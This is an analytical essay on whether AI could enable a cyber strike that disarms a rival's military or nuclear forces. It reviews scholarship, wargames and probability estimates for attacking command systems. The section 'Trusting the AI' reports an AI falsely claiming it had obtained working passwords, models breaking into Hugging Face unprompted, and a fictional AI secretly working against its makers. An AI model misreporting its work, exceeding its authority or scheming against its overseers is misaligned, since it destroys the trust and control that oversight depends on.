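Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at the Swiss university ETH Zürich, has a theory about why such operations disappoint. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), treats hacking as a form of subversion, like planting a spy in a ministry. The attacker secretly exploits weaknesses in an adversary's own systems and turns those systems against their owner. This is cheaper and less risky than using force, but staying hidden and working through somebody else's equipment take effort. That effort limits three things:

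- *Speed* is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- *Intensity* combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- *Control* is the attacker's hold over the target system and over the effects it produces.

An attacker that gains more speed, scale or control tends to lose some of the other two. If it hurries, it has less time to study the target and is more likely to misjudge what its code will do. If it spreads the code widely, more people may notice it, and it may damage systems the attacker meant to spare.

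Maschmeyer tested the theory on five disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. He chose that conflict because a leading cyber power had years to practise on a much weaker opponent, so the limits the theory predicts should have been least visible there, but he still found them. The later attack on Viasat also fits the theory fairly well. It affected a great many modems, but did little lasting damage to each one and hit customers whom Russia had no obvious reason to attack.

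A state planning a first strike chooses its own date, so it could spend years preparing to make the attack more intense and easier to control. But if its AI lead will last only months, it has to hurry, and according to Maschmeyer, hurrying makes an operation weaker or less predictable.

Jason Healey, a cyber-conflict scholar at Columbia University, objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that every operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-offs. He added that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Preventing a rival's retaliation is among the most important and urgent goals an attacker can have.

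A Lawfare reviewer of Maschmeyer's later book on subversion writes that attackers can often achieve only two of the three qualities. Two may be enough to embarrass a government or spoil a shipment of fuel, but an attacker trying to disarm a rival during a lead of a few months needs all three.

### Skill and organisation

Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that nobody can say whether hacking in general favours attack or defence, because the balance exists only between particular opponents with particular skills. She assesses it by subtracting each side's costs from the operation's value to that side. Those costs depend mainly on how well an organisation creates and manages complicated technology.

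Slayton thinks attackers have succeeded largely because many defenders manage their systems badly and because attackers usually want something simple. Stealing a file is easier than making a machine fail in a precise way. She estimated that Stuxnet very probably cost its makers much more than it cost Iran. The makers may have found this acceptable, since she also thought both sides valued what was at stake at around a hundred times what they spent.

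If Slayton is right, a lead in AI gives a lead in cyber conflict only to a country that also runs its networks and hacking units well.

Max Smeets, another ETH Zürich researcher, writes in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that an attacker needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisation that can combine them. He considers people the most important. Besides hackers, a military cyber force needs developers, testers, administrators, lawyers and analysts who understand the target. Many states have announced cyber commands but can do little with them.

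A strong AI model can supply exploits and tools, and could do part of the analysts' and testers' work. But it doesn't give a commander a plan that fits the air force's, or permission to carry it out.

Slayton, Smeets and Maschmeyer published these works before Aschenbrenner's essay, so they were not answering him or Mitre. Anyone who cites them to argue that a cyber strike could not disarm a military assumes that the limits they found in human hackers will also apply to AI. The same is true of an older statement by Martin Libicki, long an analyst at RAND. Bahrami and colleagues quote him as saying that cyberwar "cannot disarm or destroy the enemy".

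### What AI might speed up

Lohn examines how AI would change cyber conflict in general. Besides the arguments about attack and defence, he considers 48 claims, collected by Healey and two colleagues, about what makes cyber conflict distinctive. For each claim, he asks what would happen if AI became reliable enough to work alone, as good as the best experts, or better than any person.

Lohn expects AI to help most where an operation is waiting for a skilled person. AI could shorten slow jobs such as looking for flaws and working out how a finished program functions, so an attack that once took months to prepare might take weeks or days. He thinks this faster preparation would improve the attacker's position even if AI sped up defenders more. An operation that was too slow to support a ground invasion lasting days, or a missile strike lasting hours, might become fast enough.

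AI could also let a state run far more operations at once. Each team of hackers can now maintain only a limited number of footholds, and a strike on a whole military would need thousands.

Lohn thinks software agents that make their own decisions could be more useful against isolated networks because they would need less contact with their operators. Stuxnet's builders had to write its instructions in advance, whereas an agent could examine the network after crossing an air gap and adapt to what it found.

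An AI intruder would have to work with whatever computing power was available. Defenders can run the largest models on their own machines and give them as much data as they like. An intruder has to either run a smaller model on the victim's equipment without anyone noticing or exchange data with a remote server and risk detection. It can't reach a remote server from an isolated network, and the computer that controls a radar or a missile tube probably has little capacity to spare.

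### What might stay slow

Some stages of an attack are slow for reasons other than a shortage of experts. Intruders often move slowly on purpose because sudden activity sets off alarms. Defenders can add delays, for instance by requiring a person to approve large file transfers. Lohn points out that if any stage remains slow, the whole campaign remains slow too.

Suppose a campaign takes 24 months, with half spent finding flaws and writing code and half spent gaining access, waiting and getting approval. If AI made finding flaws and writing code a hundred times faster, the campaign would still take just over 12 months, which is too long for a country with a six-month lead.

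Approval can be slow because officials want different things. An intelligence agency may want to keep listening to a network that the military wants to destroy, and diplomats may worry about allies. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that during an American operation against Islamic State's online propaganda, officials had argued fiercely over whether to warn the countries that hosted the servers. Lohn doubts that even a very intelligent machine could settle such disputes, because the people involved really do disagree. He thinks leaders might let AI decide if they feared a rival was doing so. But letting AI decide to start a war is a much bigger step than using it to find software flaws.

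An ordinary software update can also close an attacker's way in, even if the defender never knew about it. Lohn thinks AI could make this problem worse for attackers by speeding up updates, or less important by helping them quickly find another way in. Like Danzig, he expects any superiority in hacking to be short-lived.

### Many attempts and many targets

Commanders distrust cyberattacks partly because any one of them may fail. AI could make more attempts possible, which Lohn says would make leaders more certain that at least one will succeed. That helps an attacker who wants to cause a blackout somewhere in a country, but one who wants to prevent retaliation needs nearly every attack to succeed.

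If an attacker targets 500 military systems with a method that works half the time, and each attempt is independent, it must be ready to make up to 13 attempts on each system to have at least a 90 percent chance of disabling them all. On average, about 500 attempts will fail. If each failure has even a 1 percent chance of alerting somebody, the chance that nobody notices is below 1 percent.

The attacker would do better to look for a single point that gives access to many systems, as the Viasat hackers did. In July 2024, a failure spread this way by accident when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, but most were working again within about a week.

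Lohn thinks AI could create more such points. If a few AI models write most of the world's software or run most of its defences, the same mistake may appear everywhere. Developers could reduce the danger by telling the models to vary their work. Armed forces also use equipment of many ages from many suppliers, so an attacker would probably have to find several of these shared weaknesses and exploit them all in the same hour.

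### The case that people were the limit

Bahrami and colleagues accept that hacking has never had the effect of a strategic weapon, but they argue that this is because people were doing the work. Analysts can study only so many targets, and teams can run only so many campaigns. Sulmeyer similarly called the shortage of experts the greatest limit on what cyber operations achieve.

They argue that Maschmeyer's trade-offs exist because managing speed, intensity and control together is too complicated for human teams. An AI system could watch each target constantly, adjust when its software changed, and keep several ways in so that it could use another if one was closed. They leave open whether AI would abolish the trade-offs or only make them less severe.

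They concede that AI helps defenders too, but expect attackers to benefit more for now. Attackers choose the time and target, and need only one way in. They can also use a model without restrictions or audits, whereas defenders have to follow rules about buying and installing software. These are good reasons to expect more break-ins, but not to expect nearly every attack to succeed at once.

Their best evidence is a series of six operations against Iran between 2021 and 2025, which they attribute to Israel. Hackers disabled about 80 percent of Iran's more than 4,300 petrol stations in October 2021 and about 70 percent in December 2023, though Iran had two years between the attacks to improve its defences. In June 2025, during a war between the two countries, hackers reportedly erased data at a bank linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and destroyed $90 million held by a cryptocurrency exchange.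 This suggests that a state can keep access to computer systems in several industries and use it when it chooses.

The six operations are much weaker evidence about AI. Three of them took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bahrami and colleagues infer that AI helps Israel maintain its access. They mention a large language model that Israeli military intelligence trained on Arabic, but most Iranian documents are in Persian. They acknowledge that the public record contains no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic cyber campaign.

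The Iranian cases don't settle the argument with Maschmeyer either, because the two sides define control differently. For Maschmeyer it means power over the target system and the effects. Bahrami and colleagues use it for the ability to repeat an attack and to influence an opponent's decisions. Even by their own definition, they see only early signs of control in the Israeli operations, with no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour. (Bahrami works for Dreadnode, a company that builds AI hacking agents, so her employer has an interest in governments taking them seriously.)

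Political restraint may also explain why past attacks did so little. Lohn warns against assuming that cyberattacks will stay mild, because the past ones happened while the major powers were avoiding war with one another. The United States and China have never tried to disable each other's armed forces, so nobody has seen the most damage they can do. Restraint is a less convincing explanation for the limited effect of Russia's cyberattacks in 2022, since Russia was willing to bomb Ukrainian cities. Russia may have expected a quick victory and wanted to keep Ukraine's networks for its own use.

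### Attack against repair

Bahrami and colleagues argue that hacking can disable a military for long if AI disables systems faster than crews can repair them. They are responding to the usual objection that people can reboot computers and restore data from backups. If AI disables 100 systems a day and crews can restore 60, the number out of action grows by 40 a day and reaches 1,200 after a month. At some point the damage is permanent in practice, even though crews could repair any single system.

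They add that an intruder could secretly corrupt the backups for weeks beforehand, so that restoring them would bring back a system the intruder still controlled. An intruder could also break machinery. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by making its protective switches connect it to the grid at the wrong moments. Replacing the largest transformers on a power grid can take 18 months to three years.

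The argument is plausible for a power grid, which has to stay connected to work. Bahrami and colleagues make it using a hypothetical attack on a regional grid, and they note that nobody has tested such a scenario at scale. The argument is less plausible for a military fighting for its survival. Once the first systems fail, the defender can disconnect the rest, accept worse service and fall back on radios and written orders. Disconnecting them would cut off many of the attacker's routes to new targets. The attacker could keep disabling systems at the same rate only if its agents were already inside the disconnected networks or could spread there unaided.

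### When a short outage is enough

A brief failure can still be valuable if other forces exploit it. In January 2026, Caracas briefly lost power as American forces entered Venezuela to seize President Nicolás Maduro. Bahrami and colleagues count this as a well-timed cyber operation. The outage may have saved lives, but special forces did the essential work, against a much weaker opponent.

The CSIS exercise Red Kraken shows how an attacker might aim for delay from the start. On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played the United States in a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than its opponent.

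The agent tried to slow American reinforcements to gain time for an attack on Taiwan. It concentrated on West Coast ports and closed or slowed them for three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. When the Americans strengthened their defences, it moved on to the commercial software that schedules military cargo, and then to corrupting the data behind those schedules.

The rules of the game determined which attacks succeeded, so the result doesn't measure what AI can do to a port. But the strategy is believable because the hackers would have to do so little. Three days of congestion could decide whether ammunition arrives before a landing. The ships, aircraft and missiles would all still work, and the United States could retaliate with any of them.

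### Agents that act alone

An attack on a whole military would probably depend on AI agents that can choose targets and act without waiting for instructions, because no human staff could direct thousands of intrusions in the same hour. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) judged such agents technically feasible but knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous one.

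They go through the usual stages of a cyberattack and find that AI could already carry out nearly all of them, or come close. The exception is the last, in which the attacker decides how to use its access and acts. In their imagined example, an agent attacking an election learns from stolen documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers and backups eight days before. The AI of 2025 could not yet make that kind of judgement reliably, though they expected it to improve. Models have since become much better at long hacking tasks, but timing an attack on an unfamiliar organisation is a different skill from completing a test network with a fixed goal.

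A disarming cyber strike would require AI agents to judge correctly, in every target network at once, when to act and what the network controlled. If one agent acted an hour early, it would warn the operators of every other target. If another misjudged what its network controlled, it might shut down a hospital, or a satellite link that also carried nuclear orders.

Autonomous agents could also help the victim. Dubber and Lazar suggest that a state might build a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed the state's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. They think this would appeal especially to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. A dead hand would make even Mitre's narrow version of the strike harder, because silencing the country's hackers could trigger it. Dubber and Lazar's main worry is that states will rush to deploy such agents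 without proper testing and then lose control of them.

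## Whether an attacker could know the strike would work, and strike in time

A government would have to order a disarming cyber strike without having seen the whole attack work. Its hackers could test exploits one at a time, but they couldn't practise thousands of simultaneous intrusions on the real target. The government would also have to strike before the rival noticed, caught up or attacked first.

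Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani have examined both problems closely, but only for nuclear forces. Winter-Levy studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani worked on technology policy at the White House. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises an interview that the careers organisation recorded with them in November 2025, more than four months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

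### An attack nobody can rehearse

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear command systems are probably among a state's best-protected networks, and that the state will use its own AI to defend them. An attacker would have to keep its access for a long time, and the victim might discover the intrusion at any point. The attacker couldn't test its malware on the real networks, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a first strike. It would have to practise on a model of the target, and the model would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of systems that governments keep secret.

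Winter-Levy considers hacking both the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command and the hardest to assess. Better AI does little against a bunker 700 metres underground, which can survive a direct hit, but it might find a way into the networks that connect the bunker to the missiles. He expects a successful intrusion mainly to give the attacker time to look for submarines and mobile launchers.

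Pimpale finds a successful nuclear first strike much more plausible, but he also expects hacking mainly to cause delay. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he says it is unlikely that anyone could completely hack the systems that let a country launch as soon as its sensors detect an attack.

A leader who approves a cyberattack that only buys time is also approving the war that follows it, probably a nuclear one.

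### How much certainty is enough

According to Winter-Levy, a single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one submarine probably could not call the result a victory. The certainty an attacker needs depends on how bad failure would be. Suppose a government counts success as a gain of 1 and retaliation as a loss of 100. It gains on average only if its chance of success is above 100/101, or about 99 percent. If the loss were only 2, a 67 percent chance would be enough.

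The lower figure may be more accurate for Mitre's narrow strike. Hackers who survived it might cause blackouts and shut ports, and a government could decide to take that risk. But the victim would still have its nuclear weapons, and the attacker would have to be confident that the victim wouldn't use them.

Some strategists also accept less than certainty against nuclear forces. Under an approach called damage limitation, which Winter-Levy says has long been American policy, losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so the ability to destroy most of an enemy's weapons is worth having. Most academic specialists disagree, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal could devastate the United States. A believer in an AI-enabled first strike could use damage limitation to argue that the strike doesn't have to be perfect. That argument is stronger once nuclear war already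 seems unavoidable, because in peacetime the president would be choosing to lose two cities when he could lose none.

### Fifty systems at once

Small chances of failure add up quickly when every part of an attack has to succeed. If an attacker must disable 50 independent systems and has a 99 percent chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If the chance for each system is 95 percent, the overall chance falls to about 8 percent. For a 95 percent overall chance, the attacker needs about a 99.9 percent chance of disabling each system.

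Lalwani says that American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of more than 150 systems. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, gives an estimate of more than 250. The same calculation for those numbers gives:

| Systems that must all fail | Chance of complete success at 95% each | Chance of complete success at 99% each | Chance needed for each to reach 95% overall |
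|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 150 | 0.05% | 22% | 99.97% |
| 250 | Under 0.001% | 8% | 99.98% |

The larger numbers probably exaggerate the difficulty, because an attacker wouldn't have to disable every system. It could leave the radars working if it blocked every channel that carries a launch order, and it can block a channel by breaking any one of its links. Suppose there are ten channels with three links each, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of breaking any given link. Its chance of blocking any given channel is then 99.9 percent, and its chance of blocking all ten is about 99 percent.

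But this approach needs 30 intrusions. If the victim has a 2 percent chance of discovering each one beforehand, it has a 45 percent chance of discovering at least one. Attacking more points therefore makes the strike more likely to succeed on the day, but also makes the victim more likely to discover it beforehand.

### When systems share a flaw

All these figures assume that the systems fail independently, but shared software can make an attack much more likely to succeed. If all 50 systems run the same software and the attacker has one exploit with a 90 percent chance of working on it, there is a 90 percent chance that all 50 fail. If the attacker instead needs a different exploit for each system, each with an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all 50 fail is about 0.5 percent.

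Relying on a single shared exploit also makes failure much worse. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of disabling each of 50 independent systems will rarely leave more than two working. If a single exploit meant to disable all 50 fails, they all keep working, and the victim knows that someone has tried to disarm it. A routine software update the week before could make the exploit fail. Winter-Levy notes that states deliberately use different software and radio frequencies for their command systems, and that some of the equipment isn't digital.

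Systems can also fail together because of how a government connects them. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* applies network theory to nuclear forces and argues that a network with a few large hubs can collapse after an attack on a small number of points. Governments may still choose such a network because it is efficient and easy to control. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them survives more damage and leaves an attacker less sure what an attack will achieve.

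The article complicates the usual advice to keep nuclear networks separate from conventional ones. Separation reduces the risk of someone hitting a nuclear system by mistake, but it also lets a deliberate attacker know exactly what it is hitting. The safest design, both separate and spread out, is also the most expensive and least efficient. These hypotheses come from theory, not from tests on a real command system.

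### Could a simulation replace rehearsal?

AI might greatly improve an attacker's model of its target. It could sort through stolen documents and intercepted signals, reconstruct how a piece of software works, and test the attack on thousands of versions of the network. It could also work out which missing facts matter most, so spies would know what to look for. An attacker who captured one radio could learn a great deal about every radio of that type.

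An attacker can't learn through computing alone that a technician replaced a component yesterday, or that a submarine captain has secret orders to launch if he loses contact. Repeating a simulation doesn't fix a wrong assumption either. If there is a 10 percent chance that the simulation is wrong about something the whole attack depends on, the attack's chance of success can't be higher than 90 percent, however many simulated attacks succeed.

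The rival can also deliberately make the attacker's model less accurate. The Modern War Institute expects advanced AI to improve deception, such as by adding fake images to satellite feeds or imitating people in the nuclear chain of command. A defender could similarly plant false network plans for spies to steal. Lalwani doubts that any state could be completely certain it had found all its rival's weapons, since it would also need to be certain it had seen through every trick.

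She asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. He might believe it too readily. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that people overestimate many technologies early on. Users who trust a machine too much stop looking for its mistakes, and a war cabinet might do the same if a simulation reported a 99.9 percent chance of success.

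A large wargame suggests that this danger is real. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong opponent. The researchers told some teams that they had an exploit in the enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), some that their own NC3 was vulnerable, some that both were true and some that neither was. They also warned the teams that this information was uncertain. Each team could face two crises, one more intense than the other.

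In the game, teams with an exploit became overconfident. They were more inclined to put their nuclear forces on alert and to launch aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear weapons, which Schneider and colleagues consider the greatest danger they found. Real leaders may be more careful, since they have more to lose than players in a game. But the result weakens the argument that uncertainty will keep a state from striking, because a state may feel certain when it shouldn't.

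### Measuring a lead from either side

An attacker also has to know when it is far enough ahead. The Modern War Institute compares this with detecting the Soviet atomic test of 1949, which American and British weather aircraft did by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. Nobody has a comparable way to detect superintelligence. A country may not be sure whether it has built one itself, and people may take a long time to agree on whether a system qualifies.

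Each side can also misjudge the other. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the cheap models of the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Americans who thought they knew how far ahead they were. Secret models could make the true gap larger or smaller than public tests suggest. To carry out a disarming strike, the leader would need to know how good the rival's defences were, which it could not learn by comparing models.

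Winter-Levy thinks the main issue is whether a country can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. If it can, its rivals are vulnerable for a time. He thinks very fast improvement in AI would make these periods more dangerous. Lalwani says governments should take that possibility seriously even if they think it unlikely.

If a country fills the ocean with sensors or builds thousands of interceptors, its rivals can see this and have time to respond. Winter-Levy points out that a sudden improvement in how AI analyses existing intelligence might go unnoticed, and an improvement in hacking could be just as hard to see. This is one of the better arguments for fearing a cyber strike in particular, because the rival might not know that it needed to respond quickly.

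The attacker's own government would still need time to test the new tools, rewrite its plans and persuade officials who had seen earlier technologies disappoint. If this took four months of a six-month lead, the government would have two months left to strike.

Such a period has a Cold War precedent. Winter-Levy cites research showing that from roughly the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but the American advantage was never enough for a splendid first strike, even though it lasted far longer than current estimates of any AI lead.

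### What a frightened rival might do

A rival that suspects a strike is coming can take several simple steps to make it harder. It can spread out its mobile launchers, send more submarines to sea and disconnect equipment from networks. Its launchers can also transmit less, giving the attacker fewer signals to intercept. Winter-Levy stresses that many such measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

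Pimpale thinks a rival that responds by building more weapons may lose anyway, because the leader's AI could make it cheaper to destroy a new silo than to build one. His argument applies less well to a cyber strike, because a spare radio or a set of written orders costs very little, and an attacker has to learn that it exists and find a way to stop it.

Other responses make war more likely. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) expect states that fear for their command systems to remove some of the steps before a counterattack. Like Goldstein and Salib, they think states might also delegate launch authority, which would make accidents more likely. They worry most about countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan.

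In 2022 North Korea declared that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. If it meant this, an intruder discovered while still preparing a strike could set off the retaliation. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing launch authority to lower commanders after an attack on the leadership, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

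Teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargame responded to their own vulnerability by delegating launch authority or turning to automation, and showed no immediate inclination to use nuclear weapons first. This is some evidence against Mueller's and Brundage's fear that a state losing confidence in its deterrent will attack. However, the two countries in the game were equally strong, and a country that expected to fall further behind every month might feel more pressure to attack.

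Such a country could also sabotage the leader's AI before any strike was ready, as supporters of MAIM expect. Pimpale also considers a treaty, but doubts that the leader would sign one that helped only the lagging country. The leader might have more reason to sign than he suggests, because it would also suffer if a frightened rival launched by mistake.

Uncertainty can also restrain both sides. The Modern War Institute observes that states unsure of the nuclear balance may build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but may also hesitate to attack. To deter an attack, a rival only needs to make the attacker seriously doubt that the strike would destroy the rival's deterrent.

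### Trusting the AI

A government would have to trust its AI to prepare the attack in secret, wait for the order, and stop if the order never came. It would also have to trust the AI's report that everything was ready. Officials could check a few of the intrusions themselves, but not thousands.

Experience so far gives officials reasons to doubt AI systems. Claude told hackers who were using it for espionage that it had obtained passwords, but the passwords didn't work. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. In *AI 2027*, the system that promises its government victory through hacking is secretly working against its makers. The scenario is fiction, but real officials would face the same difficulty if only the AI that proposed an attack could judge whether it would work.

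*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the American military has been slow to adopt AI in critical systems, partly because it is hard to verify that it will work properly. A disarming strike would be harder to verify than almost anything else, because it could not be tested under real conditions beforehand. The Modern War Institute warns that false data and other tampering could weaken whatever keeps an advanced AI system acting as its owners intend. An AI agent inside a rival's network would be exposed to such tampering because it would constantly take in data that the rival controlled.

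These problems might shrink as researchers get better at controlling AI. A leader in AI that is rushing to strike has less time to wait for that, and would be relying on its newest and least familiar models.

### Who would give the order?

Winter-Levy says the United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate an unprovoked attack. They also didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. He expects similar concerns to restrain a country with a large AI lead.

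A cyber strike might be easier to approve because it needn't kill many people directly. Pimpale similarly argues that accurate, low-yield nuclear warheads could reduce the deaths from a first strike to tens of thousands, which he considers within the range of wars that governments have been willing to start. An attack that began by switching off computers could seem milder still, though less so once leaders understood what would happen if it failed.

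Leaders would also compare the risk of striking with the risk of waiting. In the earlier example, a government that counted success as a gain of 1 and retaliation as a loss of 100 needed a 99 percent chance of success. If it expected a loss of 50 from waiting, perhaps because the rival was about to gain the same power, it would strike with a 50 percent chance. Fear of waiting could therefore raise the likelihood of a strike more than better AI would.

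### Does seeking the advantage make war more likely?

*Against racing to AGI* objects that trying to gain such an advantage raises the risk of nuclear war, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If AI seems able to find a country's missiles or disable its command systems, that country has reason to keep its weapons ready to launch quickly. It must then treat ambiguous warnings as possible attacks. A race makes this worse by increasing hostility and leaving less time to negotiate. A leader that can't convincingly promise not to dominate its rivals also gives them a reason for preventive war.

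The paper illustrates its argument with a simple game between two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Advocates of racing might give each country 2 points if both race, but the paper lowers this to 1 to account for the added dangers. Each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The danger of nuclear war therefore does not by itself show that racing is a mistake. The paper also argues that a country can influence whether its rival races, and it leaves open what a country should do if the rival is certain to race.

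Advocates reply that holding back wouldn't remove the danger if China continued. Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race, and he sees the worst outcome as an authoritarian government with an advantage that nobody can resist. Supporters of damage limitation could add that being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons makes American threats more believable and so helps deter war.

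The reply is a good reason for the United States not to fall far behind, and to use the best available AI to protect its command systems. It is a weaker reason to prepare a disarming strike, because a country can prevent a rival from dominating it without being able to dominate the rival. But Beijing would have trouble telling whether Washington was protecting its own systems or preparing a strike, since a model that finds flaws in American military software can also look for them in Chinese software.
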